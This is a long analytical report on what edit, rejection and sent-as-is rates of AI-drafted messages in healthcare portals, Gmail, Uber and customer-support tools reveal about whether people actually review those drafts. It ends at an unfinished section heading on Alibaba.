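# Edit, Rejection and Sent-As-Is Rates of AI-Drafted Messages as Evidence of Human Review

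## What an unchanged AI draft can and cannot show

Hospital record systems now draft doctors' answers to patients, email programs draft replies to colleagues, and customer-support tools propose an agent's next line. A *suggested reply* is a short, ready-made answer that a person selects with a tap or click. Google's Smart Reply, the first large deployment of such software, was offering suggested replies to email by 2016. A *draft* is a whole message that an AI system writes for a person to send, change or discard.

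Organisations that use AI drafting software generally rely on the sender to check the text, and the software's own records are the easiest evidence to get of whether that happens. If people rewrite many drafts, somebody is presumably reading them. An unchanged draft is harder to interpret, because a nurse who reads every word and agrees with it leaves the same record as a nurse who presses send without looking. *Endorsement* means sending a draft after reading it and judging that it says what one wants to say. *Passive acceptance* means sending a draft because it is there, without a check that could have led to a change.

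### From generated to sent

Suppose a patient writes overnight to ask about a side effect. The software writes a draft (generated). In the morning a nurse looks at the patient's message and the draft appears beside it (shown). She clicks on the draft to see all of it (opened), begins her reply from it (used), edits a sentence (changed) and sends the result (sent). An *audit log*, the software's record of which user did what and when, can show when each stage happened, though not every system records them all.

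Four rates come out of such a log:

- The *use rate* is the share of drafts that a person selects or starts from, whatever they change afterwards.
- The *rejection rate* is the share of drafts shown that nobody used.
- The *edit rate* is the share of used drafts whose text somebody changed before sending.
- The *sent-as-is rate* is the share of drafts that went out with no change to the text.

The use rate and the sent-as-is rate mean little without their denominators. At a hypothetical clinic, software generates 1,000 drafts in a month. Staff see 800 of them, open 400 and start a reply from 200. They edit 120 of those 200 and send the other 80 unchanged.

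| Share of | Used | Not used | Changed | Sent unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 generated | 20% | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| 800 shown | 25% | 75% | 15% | 10% |
| 400 opened | 50% | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 200 used | 100% | 0% | 60% | 40% |

By the definitions above, the rejection rate is 75 percent and the edit rate is 60 percent. The sent-as-is rate for the same 80 messages is 8, 10, 20 or 40 percent, depending on the denominator.

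Drafts that nobody needs can make the denominator of a use rate much larger. Mandal and colleagues (2025), in *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, found that a New York health system generated drafts for every incoming patient message, including the 80 percent that got no reply. Even if staff had started every reply from the draft, they could hardly have used more than 20 percent of all drafts generated. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, an account of the same work, reports a use rate of 19.4 percent, but that rate covers only cases where the system showed a draft.

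Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, found that hospital studies typically measure use of AI drafts by how often clinicians click "Start with Draft" instead of "Start Blank Reply". The click shows that a clinician started from the draft, but not how much of it they kept. In the Groningen study *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, some clinicians started from the draft and then deleted more than 90 percent of it.

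The choice of denominator can greatly change the sent-as-is rate. *Real-world deployment and longitudinal evaluation* (Roller, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026) analyses 22 months of logs from a telemedicine service at the Charité hospital in Berlin. The software proposes messages to kidney transplant patients by filling in templates that staff revised and approved beforehand, so the texts vary much less than free AI drafts would. Of 22,157 proposed messages, the telemedicine staff sent 16,006 unchanged and 815 after a change. The sent-as-is rate is therefore 72 percent of messages generated and 95 percent of messages sent. The other 5,336 messages do not give an exact rejection rate, because the analysis counts those that staff discarded together with those that expired after five days.

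Staff sent 90 percent of the generated appointment reminders unchanged, but only 16 percent of the generated messages about abnormal readings such as a high temperature. Most of this difference comes from messages staff did not send, which an edit rate leaves out. They sent only a fifth of the abnormal-reading messages and left about 80 percent of those unchanged, compared with about 92 percent of the appointment reminders they sent.

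### Counting characters

An edit rate counts a corrected comma the same as a rewritten message. To measure how much changed, researchers often use *edit distance*, the number of character changes needed to turn the draft into the sent message. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* lists it, with message length, among the common measures for AI-drafted replies. In *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers*, Afshar, Gao and colleagues (2024) used a version called Damerau-Levenshtein distance at UW Health, a hospital system in Wisconsin. It counts each insertion, deletion or substitution of a single character, and each swap of two neighbouring characters, as one change.

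An AI draft might read "Hello Ana, take 5 mg at night." If a doctor changes "Hello" to "Dear", the edit distance is 4, because three letters are replaced and one is deleted. If the doctor instead types a zero after the 5, the edit distance is 1, but the dose is ten times as large.

Researchers usually scale the distance to compare long and short messages. One way is 1 − d/n, where d is the distance and n is the length of the longer text, so identical texts score 1. The new greeting then scores 0.87 and the new dose 0.97, so the dose change looks more trivial. In a 400-character message, the extra zero would score about 0.998. Afshar and colleagues, also using a scale from 0 to 1, called scores from 0.975 up to 0.9999 "nearly identical", scores from 0.6666 up to 0.975 "similar", and lower scores "different". If scores were calculated as 1 − d/n, a 400-character message would still count as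 nearly identical after ten single-character changes, which is enough to correct a dose, a date and a missing "not". Their lowest category also includes drafts that staff never used, so it combines rejection with heavy rewriting.

Edits to clinical details are common, at least in medical records. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) sorted the changes in 200 clinician-edited AI drafts of visit notes into 713 units. About 27 percent of the units involved medication, often a dose or a frequency, and 3 percent involved empathy or politeness. One recurring edit changed "due to" to "likely due to", adding a single word that softens a claim about the cause of an illness. The researchers had only the text, so they could not tell why a clinician made any particular change.

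Edits can be measured by meaning instead of by characters. Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared AI drafts with replies that clinicians had written independently. A language model trained for the task searches the draft for content that matches each sentence of the clinician's reply. Sentences without a match count as expected additions, and unmatched text in the draft counts as expected deletions. A combined score runs from 0 (nothing matches) to 1 (everything matches). Three small models with no special adaptation averaged 0.10 on one set of patient messages. They averaged 0.58 on a looser score, based only on whether the draft covers the same themes, such as test results or follow-up plans.

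So a clinician starting from an empty page would seldom write what those drafts contain. This method does not measure how much the same clinician would change a draft already on the screen. If seeing the draft influences the clinician, I would guess that they would change less than the difference between the draft and what they would have written alone.

### Why a draft goes out unchanged

At best, the sender of an unchanged draft read it, checked it against what they knew and found it right. Sometimes the sender reads it and would have put it differently, but sends it anyway because little depends on the wording, as with a reminder to bring an insurance card. In both cases, the sender could have stopped an error. A sender who only skims may catch a wrong name but miss a wrong dose, and some senders do not read the draft at all. The log entry is the same in all these cases, although they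 differ in *review depth*, meaning how thoroughly a person checks a draft's facts, omissions, tone and commitments.

The Charité messages fit more than one of these explanations. Roller and colleagues looked at 20 edited reminders and 20 edited messages about abnormal readings. In the reminders, staff had mostly adjusted the wording or added something like a birthday greeting. In the messages about abnormal readings, they had added the patient's history, mentioned earlier phone calls and sometimes made the advice more urgent. This suggests that staff put their effort where the content mattered, but the edits would look much the same if staff had stopped reading the routine reminders after the first few hundred. The share of proposed messages that staff sent, changed or not, rose from roughly 55 to 66 percent in the first months to around 90 percent at the end. Roller and colleagues interpret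 the rise as a sign of growing familiarity and trust, but staff who trust the drafts more may also check them less.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Researchers described it first in aviation and later in medicine, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that the review covers, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Real systems err much less often, and no patient depended on the ratings, so the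 figures do not carry over to an inbox. They do show that expertise protects only partly against the bias. Some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice, since in another experiment wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether they thought it came from AI or from a human expert.

Drawing on older research into automation, *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) separates errors of commission from errors of omission and adds that training alone does not prevent them. With a draft, commission means sending a false statement it contains, and omission means failing to notice what it leaves out. Omission is probably harder to avoid, since there is nothing on the screen to correct. Seegmiller and colleagues found language models especially weak at asking patients for further information, and a draft that lacks a necessary question can still read well.

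A draft can also influence someone who doesn't particularly trust the AI. A *default* is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, and people tend to stay with defaults even when changing them is easy. A clinician who has to choose between "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply" at least decides whether to use the draft. Once they choose it, the draft's wording becomes the default, because it stays unless they type something else. Software that puts the draft straight into the reply box skips the first decision, so its sent-as-is rate, as a share of drafts shown, would probably be higher even if people read just as carefully.

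### A model with two unknowns

A little algebra shows how much room these explanations leave. Let S be the sent-as-is rate among used drafts, q the share of used drafts that the sender reads closely, and f the share of closely read drafts that the reader would leave alone. Assume that a draft which nobody reads closely always goes out unchanged. Then

S = (1 − q) + qf

The term 1 − q covers the drafts that people skimmed or never read, and qf covers the drafts that passed a real check. In the invented clinic, staff used 200 drafts and sent 80 of them unchanged, so S = 0.40. Very different habits produce that figure:

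| q | f | Read closely | Read closely and left alone | Not read closely | Total unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.40 | 200 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 150 | 30 | 50 | 80 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 80 | 80 |

If q = 1, a close reader approved all 80 unchanged messages, but if q = 0.60, nobody read any of them closely, and every draft that was read closely needed a change.

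One equation cannot settle two unknowns, but it does limit one of them. Rearranging gives 1 − S = q(1 − f). Since f cannot be less than 0, the right-hand side cannot be more than q, and so

q ≥ 1 − S

People read closely at least as many drafts as they change, which for the clinic means at least 60 percent of used drafts. This lower bound is informative only when edits are common. For the messages that Charité staff sent, S is 0.95, so the share read closely could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent.

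Trends in the sent-as-is rate are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose the clinic's rate among used drafts rises from 0.40 to 0.55, starting from q = 0.75 and f = 0.20. The drafts could have improved, raising f to 0.40, while people read as closely as before, or q could have fallen to about 0.56 with drafts of the same quality.

All of this assumes that only close readers edit drafts, which is doubtful. A nurse can add a birthday greeting to a reminder without checking the appointment date. If people change a share e of the drafts that nobody reads closely, the bound weakens to q ≥ (1 − S − e)/(1 − e). With S = 0.40 and e = 0.20, the minimum share of drafts read closely drops from 60 to 50 percent, and with e = 0.60 it drops to zero. This is one reason to be wary of high edit rates as well as low ones. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction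 rate is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, and recommends reviewing individual cases alongside the numbers.

Researchers can test the assumption with a *planted error*, a mistake they put in a draft on purpose to see whether reviewers correct it. Sánchez describes a similar trial of diagnostic advice, in which all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those whose advice contained none. In a message log, researchers can look for drafts that somebody changed but sent with the planted error still in them. These drafts count towards the edit rate even though the sender missed the mistake.

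## Gmail: Smart Reply in 2016 and Help Me Write in 2026

The earliest large set of usage figures for suggested replies comes from Inbox by Gmail, an email app that Google ran alongside Gmail. Google's engineers had looked at several million emails with their replies and found that about a quarter of the replies had 20 words or fewer. Typing even a short reply on a phone is slow, so they built a system that offered three complete replies the user could choose from with one tap. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes how the system worked and how often people used it.

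### How Smart Reply chose three replies

A neural network first screened each incoming email by estimating how likely the recipient was to answer it from a phone. This filter was meant to prevent suggestions on newsletters, automatic notifications, open-ended questions and sensitive topics. About 11 percent of messages passed.

For those messages, a second network ranked possible replies. It had learned from tens of millions of emails and their answers to predict a reply one word at a time. The score of a reply r, made up of the words r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, to an original message o is

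P(r | o) = P(r₁ | o) × P(r₂ | o, r₁) × P(r₃ | o, r₁, r₂) × …

A network like this can produce any sentence that people commonly write, so it might suggest "thanks hon!" as a reply to a stranger. To prevent this, the engineers restricted it to a fixed set of replies. They collected the sentences that people sent most often, grouped them by intent (thanking, declining, asking for a time) and had human raters check the groups. The set had to be large because email covers far more situations than Uber's chat between drivers and riders.

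Ranking alone gave people little choice. For the message "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", the top ten replies were all versions of yes, even after an adjustment that marked down very generic answers. A diversity rule then picked three replies to show the user. It went down the ranking and skipped any reply that repeated an intent already chosen. If the top two included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no, the rule replaced the third with the best available no. When a message drew only negative replies, the rule added a positive one in the same way. For the meeting, the user saw "Sure, I'll be there", "Yes, I can" and "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow".

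The network seldom ranked a refusal highly. Kannan and colleagues think this is because people probably say yes more often in email and may prefer to say no less directly. They added a refusal anyway to give the user "a real choice".

### What Google counted

Smart Reply assisted with 10 percent of the replies that people sent from the mobile app. The share of suggestions that people used is a different figure, which depends on how many mobile replies they sent. Suppose 1,000 emails arrive and 110 come with suggestions. If the recipients send 100 replies from their phones, Smart Reply assisted with 10, so people used a suggestion on 9 percent of the emails that had one. If they send 300, it assisted with 30, and the figure is 27 percent. Kannan and colleagues do not give the number of mobile replies, so readers cannot calculate the real figure from the paper.

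Smart Reply generated about 12,900 different suggestions a day, and people used 4,115 of them, or 32 percent, at least once. That percentage is a share of distinct texts, not a use rate, because "Thanks!" counts once whether one person taps it or a million do.

Of the suggestions that people selected, 45 percent were in the first position, 35 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. The first position held the reply that the network ranked highest, and the third often held a negative reply that the system had forced in. People may have favoured the first reply because it suited them best, or because it was the first one they saw. Either effect alone, or a mix of the two, could produce these shares. Google could have separated the two effects by showing the same three replies in random order, but Kannan and colleagues report no such test.

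"Smart Reply: Automated Response Suggestion for Email" takes the third position's 20 percent share as a sign that the diversity rule is crucial, since that position usually holds the reply that differs from the other two. Its experiment on live users is better evidence. Switching the rule off and showing the three highest-scoring replies lowered the click-through rate by about 7.5 percent in relative terms, for example from 20 clicks per 100 to 18.5. People who tapped without reading would have kept tapping, so the lost clicks must have come from people who looked at three near-duplicates and found none suitable. Because the 7.5 percent is a net loss, it is only a minimum for the share of clicks that came from such readers, and it doesn't show how everyone else chose.

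*Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues, 2017) gives similar evidence for Google's next version of the system. It reports how often people clicked a suggestion when the app showed some, but only relative to the 2016 version. An early build that tended to offer long and overly specific replies reached 67 percent of the old click rate. Giving short, common replies a higher score raised this to 88 percent, and better training data together with a new network design that could also use details such as the subject line raised it to 104 percent. For the message "Did you manage to print the document?", the system suggested "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done" without the scoring change, and "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't" with it.

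Users evidently noticed the difference. But Google was tuning the system for clicks, and a generic reply probably gets more clicks partly because it is an acceptable answer to almost any email, even one the user hasn't finished reading.

These figures don't cover what people did after the tap. A reply counts as assisted whether the person selected "Yes, I can" and added nothing or went on to add "but I have to leave at three", so the 2016 data contain neither an edit rate nor a sent-as-is rate. The engineers also couldn't compare individual emails with the replies to see if they matched, because under Google's privacy rules they could inspect only aggregate statistics on anonymised sentences.

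### Selecting "Sure, I'll be there"

In one respect, tapping a suggested reply is better evidence of reading than sending a draft unchanged. A draft can run to several paragraphs, and the sender may have read only the first. "Sure, I'll be there" is four words long and appears next to a refusal, so a person who taps it has very likely read it and preferred it to the alternative.

But a person can read the suggested reply without reading the whole email. If the third paragraph of an invitation moves the meeting to seven in the morning, someone who stopped after the first can accept without knowing about the change. Accepting also commits the person to attend, and a record of taps doesn't show whether they checked their calendar first. Nor does it show that they would have written an unqualified yes without the suggestion.

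An experiment in *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2022) gives some idea of how carefully people match a suggestion to an email. Wenker asked 346 employees of a manufacturer and a software company in Germany to answer twelve emails adapted from a sales manager's inbox. One group chose from replies that employees of the software company had written, another chose from AI suggestions, and a third saw the same AI suggestions but had only a few seconds for each email. Everyone could type an answer instead, and Wenker shuffled the order of the suggestions. The table gives the share of answers that participants took from the suggestions.

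| | Human-written suggestions | AI suggestions | AI suggestions, with a time limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve emails | 92.1% | 87.4% | 83.0% |
| Email asking for an arrival time | 88.9% | 66.6% | 59.4% |
| Email asking two questions | 83.3% | 69.6% | 54.0% |

Participants accepted fewer suggestions when a generic reply did not answer the email, so many were checking for fit. Acceptance fell further under time pressure, whereas it should have risen if people in a hurry simply took whatever was offered. Wenker attributes this to people quickly typing their own reply instead of stopping to consider a suggestion that is nearly right.

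The overall rates are probably higher than they would be at work. Participants were answering emails that were not their own and were instructed, when in doubt, to reply in a neutral to moderately agreeable way, which matched the mostly positive suggestions. Even so, some participants described checking less. One wrote that with suggested replies "you don't have to read the emails quite so carefully". Others deliberately typed a suggestion word for word into the free-text box, apparently to keep control of the message. Software that counts clicks would record those replies as rejections.

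Wenker also scored the tone of the messages from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). The AI suggestions averaged 0.55 and the human-written ones 0.36, while the answers participants gave with them averaged 0.58 and 0.47, respectively. Wenker takes this as evidence that suggestions prime people, influencing what they want to say without their noticing. But participants took around nine in ten of their answers straight from the list, so the answers would follow its tone even if nobody's intentions had changed. Researchers would have to look separately at the messages people typed to tell whether the suggestions had changed what they wanted to say.

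### Suggested replies in live conversations

*Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), by Hohenstein, Kizilcec, Malte Jung of Cornell University and colleagues, reports two randomised experiments. The team built a chat program that showed suggested replies above the usual text box. Tapping a suggestion sent it at once, so every suggestion that a person used in this program went out unchanged.

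In the first experiment, 219 pairs of crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk discussed how the platform should handle unfairly rejected work and had to agree on three changes. The researchers randomly assigned each person separately to see suggestions from Google's reply software or not. Nobody knew whether their partner had them. Suggested replies made up 14.3 percent of all messages, and people who had them sent 10.2 percent more messages per minute.

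Random assignment let the researchers estimate how a partner's use of suggested replies affected the other person. The more suggested replies people received, the more positive the messages they sent back, including the ones they typed themselves. The effect is small in practice. On a scale from −1 to 1, positivity rises by about 0.18 if a partner goes from sending no suggested replies to sending only suggested replies, which implies a rise of about 0.03 at the actual rate of 14 percent. Seeing suggestions on their own screens also made people's messages slightly more positive, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suggested replies people had tapped.

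People whose partners actually used more suggested replies rated those partners as more cooperative and felt closer to them. People who *believed* their partner was using suggested replies gave lower ratings on both counts. They were not good at telling, and the correlation between suspected and actual use was only 0.22. The lower ratings presumably mean that people see a suggested reply as a weaker sign that the sender meant it. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes a related experiment in which participants tended to blame the AI when a conversation went badly.

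The second experiment comes closer to testing whether people endorse what they tap. The researchers assigned 291 new pairs to one of four conditions: Google's suggestions, only positive suggestions, only negative ones, or none. The positive list included "I can't agree more", and the negative list included "I don't get it" and "No you are not". The program drew from these lists at random, regardless of what the pair was discussing.

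Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions or with Google's, by about a third of a standard deviation in each case. The conditions hardly differed when the researchers left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, so the suggestions had little effect on the tone of what people typed. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) summarises an experiment by Mieczkowski and colleagues with a compatible result. The suggestions were more positive than ordinary human messages, but the messages people wrote while seeing them were not.

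The tone shifted when participants were shown a random list of negative remarks, so some of them must have sent messages they would otherwise have worded differently or not sent at all. If they had tapped only the suggestions that matched what they were about to say, they would have typed their own messages when none fit, and the tone should have stayed about the same. These participants passively accepted the tone of the suggestions in a chat between anonymous strangers with very little at stake. The experiments measured speed, tone and how partners rated each other, so they do not show whether suggestions changed which three proposals a pair agreed on.

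The researchers also excluded six pairs, about 3 percent of the total, from the first experiment because more than three-quarters of their messages were suggested replies and they had no meaningful conversation. That was reasonable in a study of conversation, but it means the published averages leave out the clearest cases of people tapping through a task.

### The 70 percent figure for Help Me Write

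Help Me Write uses Google's Gemini model to draft a whole email from a short instruction, such as a request for a thank-you note after an interview. The feature began as a paid service. Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* announced in January 2026 that it was becoming free for everyone, starting in the United States. At the same time, Google replaced Smart Replies with Suggested Replies, which use the conversation to draft an answer in the user's style.

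That week Munis (2026), in *Google takes first steps toward an AI product*, reported from internal Google data that 70 percent of business users of Help Me Write in Gmail or Google Docs "took Gemini's suggestion". 9to5Google's *Gmail adding voice input, Gemini for Google Chat, Meet ‘Translate for me’* (2024) had already quoted the same percentage, for the same users and products, from a Google event in April 2024. Google may have measured it again and got the same result, but the near-identical wording suggests that it reused the old figure. If so, the 70 percent describes a paid product for businesses, long before the free release and the drafts in the user's own style.

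Smart Reply's 10 percent is a share of messages, while the 70 percent is a share of people, so we can't conclude from them that people now accept seven times as much AI text. Someone who asks for ten drafts and keeps only one may well count as a user who took the suggestion.

The number of drafts per person makes a great difference. Suppose that Google counts everyone who has accepted at least one draft, and that each user accepts any given draft with the same probability p, independently of the others. After n drafts, the share of users who have accepted at least one is

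1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 0.70 and solving for p gives the share of drafts that people accept:

| Drafts requested per user | Share of drafts accepted |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 33% |
| 10 | 11% |
| 30 | 4% |

Real users vary, and Google may count differently. Still, the same 70 percent could come from people who keep most of their drafts or from people who discard nearly all of them.

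Smart Reply offered suggestions that users hadn't requested, while Help Me Write users had asked for a draft and so presumably wanted one. The 70 percent figure also covers Google Docs, where the text may never become a message.

The meaning of "took" is also unclear. The Nation Thailand's *Google Workspace* reprints Google's 2024 text, in which the next figure is the share of people who insert AI-generated images into their presentations. The Help Me Write figure may likewise count clicks on a button that inserts the draft into the email. If so, it is a kind of use rate and includes people who then rewrote the whole draft.

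### Gmail's drafts since January 2026

Google does not seem to have published an edit rate or a sent-as-is rate for either feature. Its 2026 product announcements describe what the software can do and leave the checking to the user. In *More personalized and proactive assistance in Gmail coming to business customers*, Blake Barnes (2026), Gmail's head of product, gives the hypothetical example of an employee who asks for a quick status email to a colleague about a project. Gemini searches the employee's emails, chats and files and writes the message, with dates and budgets, "ready for your review".

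To review that email properly, an employee would have to open the files and check the dates and budgets. Barnes presents not having to track down such details as the feature's main benefit. An employee who knows the project well may spot a wrong budget from memory, but otherwise the check takes much of the time the draft was supposed to save.

By May, most paying customers had access to these drafts and to drafts that match the tone of their earlier emails (Google, *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail*, 2026). Matching tone makes an unchanged draft harder to interpret. People who found the older drafts stiff had a reason to edit them, and while changing the greeting they might have noticed a wrong date. If the draft already sounds like the sender, the edit rate should fall even among people who check the facts as carefully as before, and senders lose some chances to notice a mistake.

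Edits have also become harder to interpret. In July, Google's *New refinement capabilities allow custom editing with Help me write in Gmail* (2026) introduced typed instructions for changing a draft, in addition to preset options such as "Formalize" and "Shorten". If a user asks for a deadline in the second line, Gemini rewrites the draft, so the edit distance between the first draft and the sent email could be large even though the user typed only a few words. An instruction to add a missing deadline shows that the user noticed the omission, while one click on "Formalize" is much weaker evidence of review. Either way, the result is a new AI draft that somebody would have to read.

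In November, Google (2026) began extending the basic version of Help Me Write, without the personal context, to all adult users of its Workspace office software. It is on by default, but users and administrators can turn it off. Many of the new users will not have chosen a drafting tool, so the 70 percent figure from paying businesses is a poor guide to how they will treat its drafts.

For now, Gmail users still press send themselves. In *Google’s guru of Gmail says there are 3 different types of AI users* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Barnes said that people remain the "ultimate arbiter" of what goes out, but that Gmail would eventually offer to send certain kinds of email automatically for those who want it. Every email sent that way would count as unchanged, so any future sent-as-is rate for Gmail will have to exclude them to be evidence of whether users read the drafts.

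## Suggested replies for Uber drivers and customer support agents

Drivers have more reason than most people to tap a suggested reply. After Uber added chat to its app in early 2017, drivers on their way to a pick-up had to type replies to riders at the wheel. *OCC* (Weng, Bell and colleagues, 2019) cites research in which an accident was about six times as likely during texting as during ordinary driving. It describes one-click chat, Uber's alternative to typing, which shows the driver four replies to the rider's latest message. Tapping a reply sends it immediately, so the driver can't edit it.

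### How one-click chat finds four replies

Riders ask the same few questions in many spellings, such as "where ru". Uber's engineers trained a language model on millions of anonymised chat messages to turn each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that messages with similar meanings get similar vectors. They then labelled a few thousand messages by intent and averaged the vectors for each intent. When a new message arrives, the system compares its vector d with the average D for each intent:

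similarity = (d · D) / (|d| × |D|)

The result is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction. The system picks the intents with the highest scores and looks up the matching replies.

The replies Uber suggests to drivers started as the most common answers in past chats. A content strategist and Uber's legal team then revised them (Bell, Zheng and Aras, 2018, *Improving Driver Communication through One-Click Chat, Uber's Smart Reply System*). When a rider asks "Where are you right now?", the driver can answer "Sorry, still in traffic" or "I am at your pick-up address", say that the car is coming, or ask for a phone call.

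In tests, the highest-scoring intent was correct for 76 percent of messages, and the correct one was among the top four for more than 90 percent. Correct guesses can be counted as errors when a message makes two points. One rider wrote that the car was for her daughter, who was going to school and coming right back. The system's first guess was that the driver would be picking up somebody else, and its second was that the message gave a destination. Both were right, but the engineers had labelled the message only with the destination, so the test counted the first guess as wrong.

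### Why drivers tap so often

In English-speaking countries, riders and drivers both wrote messages on 23 percent of trips. Weng and colleagues report that more than 71 percent of these two-way chats included suggested replies, which is about 16 percent of all trips.

The 71 percent is a share of conversations, and a conversation apparently counts if the driver taps a suggestion even once. If drivers sent three messages per conversation and were equally likely to tap a suggestion each time, they would reach 71 percent by tapping for only 34 percent of their messages. Smart Reply's 10 percent was a share of individual replies, so the two figures are not comparable. Uber's figure also excludes drivers who saw the suggestions and never answered, so it doesn't give a rejection rate.

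Weng and colleagues call the 71 percent consistent with the system's 76 percent accuracy. The two numbers are probably close by coincidence, because accuracy is the share of single messages for which the system's top intent is correct, while drivers choose from four replies.

A high use rate is unsurprising for such narrow questions. Messages average four or five words, and one intent accounts for about 15 percent of them. The driver usually knows the answer without looking anything up. Riders can also see the car on their map, so they would soon notice if "I am at your pick-up address" were false.

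The cost of typing matters too. Let v be the value to the driver of sending their own words, s the value of sending the best suggestion, and c the extra cost of typing. The driver should tap whenever

v − s < c

At a desk, c is a few seconds of work, so someone who taps probably finds the suggestion nearly as good as what they would have typed. A careful driver may tap a reply that fits badly, because c on the road includes the risk of a crash. A driver who has stopped for petrol might read "Sorry, still in traffic", know it is not quite true, and send it anyway because it is close enough and safer than typing. Wenker's office workers often typed their own answers when they were short of time, but typing was easy for them.

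### Adherence in *Generative AI at Work*

Customer support agents who work by chat have keyboards and get harder questions than Uber drivers do. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 agents who worked for a large company that sold business software to small American firms. Most of the agents were in the Philippines, and a typical chat took about 40 minutes, much of it spent diagnosing the problem.

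The company gave some of these agents an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The data cover 1,636 agents who had access. The assistant suggested replies and linked to technical documents, and agents could edit or ignore the suggestions. Its developer had trained it on past support chats, giving extra weight to chats handled by the best agents. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average with the assistant.

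The study measures *adherence*, the share of generated suggestions that an agent adopted. A suggestion counts as adopted if the agent copied it or typed something very similar. Average adherence was 38 percent, and the middle half of the monthly figures fell between 23 and 50 percent.

This definition catches people who retype a suggestion, whom a count of clicks would miss. But it also includes agents who would have written "Happy to help" anyway. If u is the share of suggestions that agents really take up, and b is the chance that they type a match by themselves the rest of the time, measured adherence is

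A = u + (1 − u)b

If b were 0.10, for example, an adherence of 0.38 would mean that agents took up only 31 percent of suggestions. Researchers could estimate b by running the assistant in the background on chats where the agent couldn't see it. Adherence also misses some use of the suggestions, because an agent who reads one and puts the idea in their own words counts as having ignored it. Copied and retyped suggestions count alike, so the 38 percent is not a sent-as-is rate.

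Adherence rose over time, mostly among agents who had followed fewer suggestions at first. The third of agents with the lowest initial adherence started below 20 percent, and their rate rose by more than half by the fifth month. The top third stayed just above 50 percent. Agents with more than a year in the job started at 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for those with less than three months, but the gap closed within five months.

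Agents who followed more suggestions also gained more. Productivity rose by about 10 percent in the fifth of agents with the lowest adherence in their first month, and by close to 25 percent in the highest fifth. Following the suggestions may have caused the difference, or the agents with the most to gain may have followed more of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that low adherence wasn't simply the right choice for some agents, because those agents later followed more suggestions. That is reasonable, but adherence would also rise if agents got tired of checking.

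The best reason to worry that agents rely too much on suggestions comes from the most skilled agents. Their adherence to suggestions rose as fast as everyone else's, but they gained little speed, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted adequate suggestions instead of working out better answers. To confirm this, researchers would have to show that quality fell in the chats where these agents followed a suggestion.

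### When the assistant stopped working

The assistant sometimes failed for a few minutes or hours. On September 10, 2020, for instance, an engineer crashed it with a load test, and for a while almost no chats received suggestions. These failures let the researchers see what agents could do without it.

Agents who had used the assistant still finished chats roughly 15 to 25 percent faster during outages than before they got it. The improvement was small if the outage came a month after they gained access and larger after three months. Agents who had followed many suggestions from the start showed this improvement, while those who had often ignored them were no faster during outages than before. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that agents learned by trying suggestions and seeing how customers responded.

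If agents had sent suggestions without ever taking in the words, it is hard to see what they could have learned from them. The growth over time and the difference between high and low adherence both fit the idea that many agents read at least some of what they sent. But other explanations could account for part of the result:

- **Different chats.** Outages were rare, and the chats that happened to fall in them may have been easier. The estimated time savings were actually larger during outages than when the assistant worked (10 to 15 percent). Learning alone would not explain why agents did better without a useful tool, so either the chats differed or the estimates are too noisy to compare.
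- **Different agents.** Those who followed suggestions early may also have been quicker learners. They would then have improved more over three months whatever they did with the assistant.
- **Partial outages.** Some failures affected only agents who logged in after the crash or who used a particular server. In those cases, some of the "outage" chats may still have had suggestions.
- **The technical documents.** Agents could have learned how to fix a problem from the linked pages and not from the suggested replies.

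Length was the only outcome available for these chats, so the faster ones may not have been better. The researchers also found that less skilled agents began to write more like highly skilled ones after getting the assistant, but the text they compared includes wording copied from the assistant. Comparing only what agents wrote during outages would show whether they had learned the wording.

Even if agents learned from the suggestions, they may not have checked them before sending. An agent can send a suggestion unread, see the customer reply "that fixed it", and scroll up to find out what worked. People can also learn a wrong answer by repeating it. The outages are decent evidence that agents paid attention at some point over several months, but not that they reviewed any given message in time to stop a mistake.

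### Unchanged and edited suggestions at Alibaba

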